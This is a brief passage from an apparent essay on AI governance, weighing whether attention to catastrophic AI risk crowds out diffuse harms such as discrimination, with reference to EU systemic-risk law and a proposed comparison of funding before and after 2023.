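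*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the result as evidence about individuals but not about institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Laws offer some support for this concern, because a definition of catastrophe that requires a single incident leaves out discrimination that builds up over many small decisions. But the EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so attention to very large dangers doesn't have to exclude such harms. To find out whether it usually does, researchers would have to compare how funders and legislators divided their money and time before and after the warnings of 2023.
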